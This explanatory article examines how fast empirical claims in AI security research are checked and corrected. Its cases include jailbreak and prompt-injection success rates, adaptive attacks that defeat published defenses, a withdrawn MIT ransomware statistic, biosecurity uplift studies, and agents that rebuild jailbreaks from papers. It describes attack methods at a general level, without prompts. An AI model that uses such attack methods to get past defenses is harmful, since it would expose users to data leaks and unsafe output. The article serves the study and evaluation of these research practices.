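# Correction and Replication of Fast Empirical Claims in AI Security Research

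## What is a fast empirical claim in AI security, and what counts as correcting one?

AI security research studies how people can attack AI systems, how well defenses stop those attacks, and how AI can help people attack or protect ordinary software. Most of its results are empirical, meaning that someone ran an experiment or counted incidents and reported a number. An empirical claim is fast when others can read and act on it before anyone outside the original team has checked it. Claims in this field are usually fast because researchers tend to post their papers online months before a referee approves them, and companies publish reports that no outside referee sees.

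Four kinds of claim are common. The first is that an attack works, such as a rewording that gets a chatbot to answer 65 of 100 requests it would normally refuse. The second is that a defense works, such as a filter that reduces those 65 answers to one. The third is that a model can find or fix vulnerabilities (it fixed 60 of 100 known flaws in open-source programs). The fourth is that criminals already use AI in some way (a language model wrote a third of the fraudulent e-mails that a security company intercepted last quarter). The figures here are invented, but real claims take the same form. The claims differ in who can check them. Anyone with access to the chatbot can test the rewording. Checking the patches requires a reliable way to tell whether a flaw is fixed, and the e-mails may be in records that only the company holds.

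### Measuring attacks and defenses

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an e-mail or web page that the model will read, hoping to divert it from the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm particular people, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

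The standard measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge rules that the attack succeeded. The judge can be a simple rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as a function J that takes a request and the model's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the simplest case, with one try at each of n requests, the rate is

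$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

where P_i is a harmful request, τ is whatever the attack does to its wording, and L is the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues set beside J an ideal criterion s, roughly the verdict that an expert would reach by applying the developer's policy with care. Researchers want to know about s, and all they ever get to see is J. The gap can be wide. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that many judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless. (The choice of judge, and the number of tries that the attacker gets, can move the rate a great deal.)

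Tests of defenses also differ in what the attacker knows. A static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defense. Spotlighting, for example, is a defense against prompt injection that uses markers to tell the model which text to trust. When Nasr and colleagues ran the stock attacks from a public test suite against it and a similar defense, the attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When they used a search program to keep rewriting the attack based on its results, the success rate rose above 95% for both defenses. The low and high rates are both correct, but only the high ones are much help to a company in predicting how the defense would do against someone who wants to get past it.

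### Reproducing, replicating and correcting

Suppose a team reports a 65% success rate for its new jailbreak and 40% for an older one, on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to separate three claims that are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that the judge counted more successes for the new method in these runs. The inferential claim is that the new method would also succeed more often on the wider range of requests from which the test set is a sample. The evaluative claim is that the new method is the better attack. They argue that published comparisons of jailbreaks often have the same flaw as a drug trial in which a new drug is judged superior because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

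The distinction helps separate reproduction from replication, two terms that many people use interchangeably. Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again with the same method and settings, which mostly tests the descriptive claim. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, new code or an independent set-up, which tests the inferential claim. A result can be reproducible but fail to replicate. Rerunning the stock attacks on the same model should give 1% for Spotlighting again, but people will still be misled if they take that figure as the defense's general strength.

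A failed reproduction is hard to interpret. Rando and colleagues point out that developers update many closed models silently, and that outsiders often test a whole system with filters before and after the model. If a jailbreak is reported to work in March but fails in June, the March result may have been wrong or the developer may have patched the vulnerability, and nobody can tell which without the March version.

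Several terms also describe what happens after someone finds a real error. A refutation is evidence that a claim is false. Anyone can produce one, and it leaves the original paper unchanged. The other terms describe changes to the record. In a correction, the authors fix the error and the paper stands, as a new version on a preprint server or with a notice in a journal. In a withdrawal, the authors or the host remove or disown the paper, with or without giving a reason. A retraction is a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper, so a preprint that no journal or conference has accepted has no publisher to retract it. Even a thoroughly refuted paper can therefore stay online with no mark on it, and a paper can be removed for reasons unrelated to whether it was right.

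### Who has checked a paper before it appears

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review. In AI security they usually do so on arXiv, a free server that has carried papers in physics, mathematics and, later, computer science since 1991. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject look at each submission before it becomes public. They check whether it is complete, properly prepared scholarship, in the right category, and contains original research of interest to the field. They can reject course projects, research proposals, plagiarism and work with falsified content.

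arXiv is explicit that this is not peer review, and its moderators give authors no feedback. Their job does not include rerunning an attack, inspecting the judge, or asking how hard the inventors of a defense tried to break it. A tidy paper with a useless judge can get through without anyone having broken a rule.

Universities, business schools and research institutes circulate working papers under their own names to invite comment. Any review is in-house, and outsiders seldom learn what it involved. The institution's name may make a working paper look more thoroughly checked than a preprint, even when it has had no more scrutiny, possibly less. A company report is reviewed by the company's own staff. If it relies on customer data or an unreleased model, outsiders cannot reproduce it. The company may also sell a remedy for the problem the report describes.

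Conference papers, the main form of formal publication in computer science, go through peer review, in which several referees read the paper and recommend for or against it. This is a meaningful check, but mostly on the text. Referees rarely run the code, and some conferences have added a separate artifact evaluation to do so.

All this takes time. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), a short theoretical paper with no experiments to rerun, took more than seven months to go from submission to approval at *PNAS*. The paper by Rando and colleagues first went online in February 2025 and appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. In that much time, developers may well have replaced every model that an experimental paper tested.

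### More papers than moderators can read

Even arXiv's light check is under strain. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then doubled again in two. In September 2026, staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

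These are totals for all fields, of which AI security is a small part, but growth has been fastest close to it. Submissions to cs.AI, the server's category for artificial intelligence, rose more than sixfold in the two years in which other categories roughly doubled, as Avasthi (2026) relays from arXiv's announcement. (Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, gives the sixfold growth to computer science as a whole, which looks like a slip.)

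On 1 October 2026 arXiv responded with a cap of two submissions per person per calendar month across all categories. A rejected paper counts toward the cap because a moderator has spent time on it, but a paper that its author pulls before arXiv announces it does not count. An older limit of three active submissions at once stays in force. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, dates that limit to 2024.

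The official reason for the cap is that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how fast people can write papers. Moderators could previously deal one by one with the few people who far exceeded that limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what a reasonable pace now is. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said more bluntly that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up the moderators' time, so everyone else's papers can wait days or weeks.

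The cap followed a stricter rule on content, under which authors who submit unchecked language model output now risk a year's suspension. arXiv requires evidence of the violation, and CERN Courier (2026) gives citations of non-existent papers as an example. Such a rule can catch an invented reference but not an inflated success rate.

In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, which was a record according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) and about 4% more than in September. One month is little evidence, since the total might have been even higher without the cap. But there is reason to expect a weak effect, because the cap counts only the person who submits the paper. Co-authors can therefore take turns, as telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, predicted that large collaborations would do.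 Avasthi thinks paper mills can also rotate submitters, and that the cap will instead burden honest researchers who happen to finish several papers at once. She would rather have machines check whether a paper's statistics can be recomputed from its deposited data, and move papers with inspectable data and code to the front of the queue. For experimental claims, that would be a bigger change than any cap, because the results would get a first test before publication.

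The cap also puts a small burden on people who correct others' work. telescoper wondered whether it covers replacement versions of papers already online. arXiv's moderation rules apply it only to new submissions, and replacements have a separate, much looser limit of one a week after the fifth version. Authors can therefore correct their own papers without using a slot, while an outsider who posts a refutation as a separate paper uses one of their two slots.

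### Why security claims are harder to check than most

An attacker tries to make a defense fail, and can study it before choosing what to do. Even a referee with unlimited time would face this difficulty, which drug trials do not have because patients are not trying to make the drug fail.

Herley gives the general form of the problem. Suppose a system is secure only if nothing bad will ever happen to it. A break-in then proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because it may be broken into later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not prove the password secure.

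The claim that a defense X is sufficient means that every system with X is in Y, and a single broken system that had X refutes it. The claim that X is necessary means that every system in Y has X. Refuting that would require showing that a system without X is in Y, but nobody can ever show that a system is in Y, so no observation can count against the claim. Herley concludes that self-correction in security works in only one direction. People can cite new attacks as reasons to add a protective measure, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, so useless measures accumulate.

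In AI security, this means that the next person to attack a defense can refute an exaggerated claim about it, whereas an exaggerated warning can be permanently impossible to refute, but only if it is vague. Herley's argument covers predictions with no time limit, such as that criminals will get through any system without a certain safeguard. A statement that a language model wrote a third of last quarter's fraudulent e-mails is an ordinary factual claim, and somebody could disprove it if the records were released.

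Some theorists think the field should advance through refutation. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos the idea that knowledge grows through counterexamples, and holds that security claims must develop the same way. That seems right for the science, but it is harder on a company that installed a defense before anyone found the counterexample.

How much a single successful attack refutes depends on the original claim. One success is enough to refute a claim that no attacker can get through. If the claim is that a defense cuts successful attacks from 40% to 5%, some successes are expected, and a critic has to show that the rate is well above 5% under a fair test. Nasr and colleagues did this for 12 defenses. Most of the originally reported rates were near zero, and most rose above 90% under adaptive attack. The attackers had ample computing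 power, on the grounds that a defense offers no real security if attackers can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

A defender could answer that few real attackers will go to that trouble, and that stopping the less determined ones is still useful. Rando and colleagues accept that defenses may be improving against average attacks, but they see barely any progress against the worst case. A strong attack therefore refutes a defense only if it stays within the limits the paper assumed for the attacker, such as what the attacker could see, how much computing power they had, and how many tries they got. If the paper doesn't state these limits, a critic has to guess what would count as breaking the defense.

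## How do unreviewed claims reach practitioners and policymakers?

Security managers and officials who act on claims about criminals' use of AI rarely have the records needed to check them. In 2025, one such claim about ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment) spread from a business school's working paper to a conference, a newsletter and the trade press. The claim stood for almost seven months before the school took the paper down.

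### How 80.83% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (10 April 2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues analysed what they described as more than 2,800 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school that has corporate members. The other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity software. The subtitle includes the phrase "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", but in the body the authors claim only that threat actors who use AI carried out 80.83% of the recorded attacks. That would include attacks by a group that had used AI only once, to correct the grammar of a ransom note.

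The calculation is easy to redo. Siegel and colleagues list eight gangs that they call AI-enabled and give the number of attacks by each: 815 for LockBit, 548 for RansomHub, 314 for Akira, and so on down to 74 for FunkSec. The eight numbers add up to 2,272, which is exactly their count of AI-linked attacks, and

$$\frac{2272}{2811} = 80.83\%$$

Nobody sorted the incidents by whether they involved AI, and every attack by a gang on the list counted.

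The 2,811 figure is the number of attacks by ten gangs in 2024. The text gives it as the total for 2023 and 2024 together, but it matches the sum of the 2024 column in a later table of the "top 10 AI-associated" ransomware groups. The 539 attacks that supposedly did not involve AI belong to two of those ten groups, Play and Medusa. By the table's heading, the AI share should therefore have been 100%, and neither that percentage nor the published one is a share of all ransomware. For a rough sense of scale, GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) counts 2,279 reported victims in a single quarter, though of a later year.

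Siegel and colleagues do not state what test a gang had to meet to be on their list. Each of the eight gangs has a footnote, and those for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta cite advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. These four gangs account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or 75%. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025) quotes an objection from Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who works on real break-ins, that CISA had never mentioned AI. The source for Akira's 314 attacks is a web page with a title about experts warning that the gang was poised to start AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the counted attacks took place in an earlier year. The source for Cactus is a security vendor's account of how it detected an infection. Only the footnote for FunkSec, which carried out 74 of the attacks, cites a report on a gang's existing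 use of AI, by the security company Check Point.

(Siegel and colleagues also have a longer table of 29 threat actors, for which they cite a Microsoft blog post and a public list on GitHub. They don't match either source to particular rows.)

The critics' main charge therefore holds. Marcus Hutchins, who is known for stopping the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, wrote on LinkedIn that the definition covered any gang known to use AI for anything at all, with no explanation of how anyone had established even that. He had tracked many of the gangs himself and said they did not use AI. Outsiders can't check his account either, but the burden of proof was on the people who put forward the percentage.

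Hutchins also objected that several of the groups had died out before 2023, but this does not affect the 80.83% figure, because none of the defunct names in the paper is among the eight gangs behind it. The paper uses those names as illustrations, presenting Emotet, Maze and Ryuk as examples of AI-style capabilities and WannaCry as an AI-powered attack. Their inclusion does suggest that nobody who knew the subject had read the draft carefully.

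### From the working paper to the trade press

The paper's executive summary omits the careful wording about "threat actors" and states that AI drives 80% of the attacks. According to *AI and Cybersecurity*, an event summary by Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the MIT group's co-director Stuart Madnick told its members' conference on 21 May 2025, 41 days after the date on the paper, that 80% of ransomware attacks are now AI-driven. This changed a count of past attacks into a claim about the present. That summer, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) reported that researchers had been "able to determine" the figure, as if they had measured it.

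MIT Sloan also ran an article for business readers, originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which cites The Register. The trade press followed on 11 September, 154 days after the paper's date, when Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of the incidents and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". He repeated the paper's totals for each gang without catching an inconsistency in them. He credits ALPHV with 189 attacks, as one of the paper's tables does, but the paper's text and a later table give ALPHV 155 and attribute the 189 to BlackBasta.

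The paper came down around the start of November. The earliest dated report of its removal is from 3 November, 207 days after the date on the paper and 53 days after Sivesind's article. Hutchins said the link had still worked a day before he wrote. By then Beaumont had called the findings almost complete nonsense in a Mastodon thread. In a longer piece, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he contrasted the claim with incident responders' findings that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched devices at the edge of a network. Those findings make it very hard to believe that AI runs whole attacks, though they don't strictly contradict the claim, since someone who gets in with a stolen password can use AI afterwards.

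MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports. Siegel told reporters that a new version was coming and restated the paper's main points: AI use in ransomware is increasing, companies can prepare, and "we should find a way to measure it". The last point is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had already reported a measurement to two decimal places.

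The promised revision does not appear in the group's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025 or in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #63* (2026), which came out about eight months after the removal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes the removal as temporary but does not give a date or place for the paper's return. The business article remains available in rewritten form as Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. In May 2026 it still carried an editor's note that the paper "is being updated". According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026), the group won a share of a €700,000 grant in January 2026. The funded project will, among other things, try to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, a measurement the 2025 paper lacked.

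### Who stood to gain

The paper's title page lists Safe Security as the affiliation of its co-founder, Vidit Baxi, and of a threat researcher. The paper does not disclose the MIT academics' ties to the company. Beaumont pointed out that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on its technical advisory board, and Techzine adds that the company was funding the collaboration. Safe Security sells an AI product that it advertises as developed with MIT, and it used the paper as evidence of the problem that the product is meant to solve. The paper's section on remedies also cites a Safe Security blog post to support automated risk assessment.

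None of this proves that anyone manipulated the numbers. The 80.83% figure would be just as flawed if the authors had no commercial ties, and a reader could find the flaw without knowing about those ties. But disclosing them would have given journalists a reason to check the figure, and might have stopped some of them from attributing it to MIT alone.

### A weak claim can come true later

By July 2026, some extortion gangs were using AI. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes operators who use it to gain leverage over victims and extract larger payments. Its leading example, FulcrumSec, started operating around September 2025, after Siegel and colleagues had published. If more gangs do this, most ransomware may soon come from gangs that use AI for some purpose, and the sentence about "threat actors utilizing AI" could become literally true.

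That would not vindicate the paper, which gave a count of attacks in 2024 without evidence. The paper's failure is also not lasting evidence of the opposite. Beaumont's verdict that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing" was likewise about a particular year, 2025.

### A classroom exercise in the biosecurity debate

A claim that reached policymakers shows the same problem over a longer period. In June 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues, also at MIT, posted the preprint *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Dual-use work can serve both medicine and weapons.) It describes a class exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied a good deal of relevant information. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents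 widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

The exercise had no comparison group, such as students who spent the same hour with a search engine and no chatbot, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added to what was already in papers and textbooks. The students also did not try to carry anything out, so the exercise could not show whether a novice would manage the laboratory work. It was good enough to show that the chatbots' safeguards were leaky, but the conclusion about wide access needed much more evidence.

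An experiment without a control group entered the policy debate, especially the argument over whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download. In 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn traced the biological citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Apart from statements by the AI company Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see, the citations all relied on that one experiment. The number of footnotes made the evidence look much more extensive than it was.

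The first controlled studies came in January 2024. The research organisation RAND had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference in viability. OpenAI gave 100 biology experts and students related written tasks, again with or without a model. The group with the model did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The studies show that the 2023 exercise could not support the confidence people placed in it, but they do not show that the models gave no help, since small samples can miss a modest effect.

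Models then improved. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 novices that used harmless stand-ins for the steps of concern. About 5% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without. The difference was not significant, and the group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual steps.

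Part of what Soice and colleagues feared had come true by 2026. Models give novices a large advantage on written problems, but the laboratory trial found no clear advantage in completing the whole task. That trial used models from mid-2025, and its result may not hold for later ones. Taking the 2023 preprint as proof would have misled policymakers about that year's models, but dismissing the subject because of the preprint's flaws would have left them poorly prepared two years later. The sensible response to a weak study of a serious risk was to fund a better one, which took between seven months and three years, depending on which later study one considers good enough.

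### Official guides and the steps in between

Official guides also draw on preprints. NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, cites many of them, as does the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned. They have little choice, because most results in the field first appear as preprints. The damage from a bad citation depends on how the guide uses it. A catalogue entry for a type of attack requires only that the attack works at all, so it would still be valid if a reported 90% success rate turned out to be 30%. But advice to install a particular defense because it stopped 99% of attacks would lose its justification if the true figure were that much lower. Guides are also slow to change. NIST issued one edition of its catalogue in January 2024 and the next in March 2025, so an error in the first could have gone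 uncorrected there for fourteen months.

The ransomware and biology claims both began with MIT's name and a number that fits in a headline (80% and one hour, respectively). MIT's name tends to stay in the coverage after the details are lost. Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* credits the university in its headline and leaves out the vendor, and it presents the April working paper as a report from the previous week. When the press repeats a claim, later readers find what appear to be several sources, although there is only one.

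In the ransomware case, the authors themselves, rather than journalists, dropped most of the qualifications in their subtitle and summary. Some later writers were more careful than the paper. For example, Rory Bathgate, writing on ransomware.org, attributes the analysis to both Safe Security and MIT Sloan and notes that "adversarial AI" is their term. His post still repeats the 80% figure, and it was online in June 2026, long after the paper had gone offline.

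In the last step, writers cite the coverage instead of the paper. Sivesind's article ends with a sentence about Siegel's other research that is almost word for word the one in MIT Sloan's own article. A correction then has to reach each copy separately. TechRadar had earlier reported that only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI. Pixel Envy noticed that TechRadar's later article on the withdrawal neither mentioned that story nor linked to it.

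Even a rebuttal can repeat a mistake of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine cited PromptLock, which researchers had discovered in August 2025, as evidence that AI-powered ransomware exists in isolated cases. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains that the university's own team had built PromptLock as a prototype, that it would not work outside a laboratory, and that security analysts had mistaken it for real malware.

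## How many published results can other researchers reproduce?

Nobody has rerun a representative sample of papers on the security of language models, so there is no overall reproduction rate. The nearest substitute for recent work is a survey of mistakes. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) covers 72 papers, selected from more than 1,000 candidates in the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences. In each paper, a language model was essential, either as the target of an attack or as a tool for a job such as finding vulnerabilities. All 72 had passed peer review, so the survey covers the better-checked part of the field.

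Fifteen researchers reviewed the 72 papers, with two of them independently checking each paper for nine pitfalls. The pairs then discussed their disagreements and took 25 of the 648 verdicts to a larger group. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so a different team would probably have judged a fair number of papers differently. The table shows how many papers the reviewers judged to have each pitfall fully present.

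| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | Readers cannot tell exactly which version of a model the authors used | 53 |
| Data leakage | The model has seen test data, or other information it would not have in practice | 15 |
| Context truncation | Inputs are too long for the model, which sees only part of them | 14 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Authors extend their findings to models they did not test | 14 |
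| Prompt sensitivity | Authors use one fixed or vague prompt, though the wording can change the result | 13 |
| Model collapse | Authors train a model on text that models wrote | 10 |
| Label inaccuracy | A model labels or judges the data and nobody checks it | 8 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on irrelevant patterns in the data | 4 |
| Data poisoning | Authors train on web data without checking it for planted material | 3 |

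Every paper had at least one pitfall in all or part of its work. Model ambiguity accounts for 53 of the 134 cases in the table. Reviewers marked it whenever even one identifier was missing, such as the exact snapshot of a hosted model, so a paper with this pitfall may be sound in every other respect.

Authors' failure to discuss these pitfalls is harder to excuse. They discussed only 41 of about 260 (15.71%), counting partial and likely cases. None of the 62 papers with full or partial model ambiguity mentioned it, although fixing it usually takes one line of text. Authors discussed the risk of using a model to label data much more often, in 60% of cases.

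The rates also differ by topic. On average, 27.78% of the nine pitfalls were fully present in papers about repairing vulnerabilities with language models, and 23.70% in papers about detecting vulnerabilities. The average was close to 20% for papers on the security and safety of the models themselves. It was lowest, at 15.28%, for papers on fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many unusual inputs to make it fail. The repair figure comes from only six papers, in which reviewers judged a pitfall fully present in 15 of 54 cases. If they had judged three of those 15 differently, repair would have ranked below detection.

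A pitfall is a reason to doubt a result but doesn't prove it wrong. Reviewers marked data leakage as likely in 27 papers, often because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues looked for direct evidence of leakage from one popular set of vulnerabilities. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and 100 functions, and no model could complete any of them. But when they added a fifth of the test data to a small model's training, its score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

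### The record before language models

These habits predate chatbots. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the same four security conferences, covering ten years of work on tasks such as detecting malware. It used a different list of ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, meaning data that doesn't represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least in part. The papers discussed 22% of their pitfalls. The reviewers hand-picked the 30 papers as representative examples, so the percentages are rough. The fall from 22% to 15.71% doesn't show a decline in candour, because the two reviews used different checklists.

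Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views. All 49 who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and on average they admitted to 2.77.

One of their experiments shows how much a pitfall can matter. A well-known detector of malicious Android apps caught 96% of them when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 85%. Links to Google's store were among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Accuracy mostly hid the problem, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because the test had ten harmless apps for every malicious one.

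Unlike these two surveys, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to rerun the experiments in all the papers they covered, which were 744 machine learning papers that the four security conferences published from 2013 to 2022. They found code for 298 of them. They followed the authors' instructions, spent up to an hour fixing whatever broke, trained models for up to ten hours, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the claimed figure. More than half of the code packages (56%) would not run at all. They reproduced the results of 59 papers, which is 20% of the papers with code and 8% of all 744.

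The other 92% were not necessarily false. Most of the papers had no code to try, and an hour is not long to get a program running when its supporting software has changed since it was written. Many packages ran but lacked a file or a setting, or produced nothing that anyone could compare with the paper. Only 11 packages ran properly and gave a different answer. Where a comparison was possible, 59 of 70 results (84%) held up. That figure is probably higher than it would be for the whole field, since authors who leave working code behind are likely to be the careful ones. Rerunning the original code also repeats any bug in it, as Olszewski and colleagues point out.

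### AI agents that rebuild an attack from its paper

That study took about eight person-years. AI agents can now do much of this work in minutes, at least for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a paper into a working attack in 28 minutes on average.

A planning agent reads the paper, along with the authors' code if there is any, and writes a specification that covers each step, prompt and default setting. A coding agent writes a program from the specification and checks that it runs. An auditing agent then compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and returns it with a list of discrepancies. The coding and auditing agents repeat this until the auditor finds no more discrepancies or they reach a limit on rounds. The system then tests the attack on the paper's own choice of model and requests,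 with the same judge where possible, and calculates the difference

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}}$$

If the rebuilt attack falls short by more than 10 percentage points, another agent looks for the cause and revises the program once. The system keeps whichever version has the higher success rate.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues did this for 30 attacks, 22 of which had official code. The mean difference was +0.26 points, with a range from −16 to +20. The mean is so close to zero mostly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Fourteen rebuilt attacks did better than reported, 14 did worse and two matched exactly. A reader who wants to know how far to trust a single figure should look at the mean absolute gap, which was 5.7 points. Eighteen of the 30 came within five points of the published rate. (Three of the printed differences do not match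 the rates beside them. Recalculating from the rates leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.)

The rule about second attempts raises the mean, because only attacks with large shortfalls got one and the better version always counted. For the six attacks that the system revised, the average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. This raised the mean over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so without second attempts it would have been around −1.5, which is still small.

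The overshoots are a bigger problem. Four rebuilt attacks beat the published rate by more than 13 points, and the rule did not send any of them back. Fang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the largest gain, 20 points, to better retries and a more consistent focus on the key word that the attack hides, which means the agents had improved the attack. The stronger version may be useful to a tester, but its success is weak evidence that the original figure was right.

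Access to official code improved the results. The 22 attacks with official code averaged 2.0 percentage points above their published success rates, while the eight without it averaged 4.5 points below. In a separate test on five attacks, the agents reached a mean success rate of 86.3% with the code and 66.5% from the paper alone, against a published mean of 77.0%. A written description is evidently not always enough to rebuild a complicated attack, as one elaborate attack fell from 100% to about 51% without its code. The average benefit of having code is likely to be smaller than this test suggests, because the five included some of the attacks with the largest gains in the main experiment.

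How far these results extend to other papers is uncertain. Fang, Zheng and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests, and tested one setting from each paper. They left out attacks on images and attacks that require access to a model's inner workings. The sample also had no papers with private data or unusual set-ups, which are probably harder to rebuild. The system used GPT-4o to judge three attacks that people had originally judged. Even if the original and rebuilt attacks have similar success rates, neither rate necessarily measures real success, because both attacks may have been scored by the same lenient judge.

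Most published success rates for this kind of jailbreak are probably honest reports of what happened on the model tested, but they are weak evidence about other models. The rebuilt version of an attack called TAP succeeded on 86% of requests against GPT-4o, close to the published 94%, and on none against the newer GPT-5.1.

### Withheld prompts and changing models

Publishing the prompts and code needed to rerun a jailbreak also lets anyone misuse it, so researchers sometimes withhold them. They may offer to share the material on request, but then others can check the result only if the researchers cooperate. Olszewski and colleagues were still waiting for access to some packages months after asking, and most of the researchers holding those packages had no dangerous material to protect.

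Researchers who have every prompt from a paper still need the same model to reproduce its results, and companies often sell several snapshots of a model under one name. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published detector of hateful posts whose inventors had said only that it used GPT-4. With three different snapshots from the GPT-4 family, it caught 82%, 62% and 41% of the hateful posts. They also tried 1,000 attacks on each of two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other. Someone who knows only that a paper tested "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could test a different snapshot, get a different figure and wrongly conclude that the paper was mistaken.

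Results for downloadable models can also vary, because users often quantize the models, storing their numbers less precisely to save memory. Against one copy of Meta's CodeLlama, 18% of attacks succeeded at full precision and 70% succeeded in its most compressed form.

Naming the model snapshot helps only while the company offers it. Once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment, however well the paper documents it. Updating a model without notice has the same effect as retiring the old version. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, one attack relied on a helper model from a provider that was no longer available, so the agents had to substitute another. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, points out more generally that exact reproduction can be impossible in subjects that change with time.

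Chance makes comparison harder still, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose that a jailbreak works 80% of the time and two teams each try it once on 100 requests. The standard error of each team's rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two teams is nearly 6 points. They would differ by more than 5 points over a third of the time even if neither had done anything wrong. (This assumes that all requests are equally hard. If some almost always work and others almost never do, the noise is smaller.) Part of the average gap between the rebuilt and published jailbreaks is therefore probably luck.

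### GPT-4 and 15 known vulnerabilities

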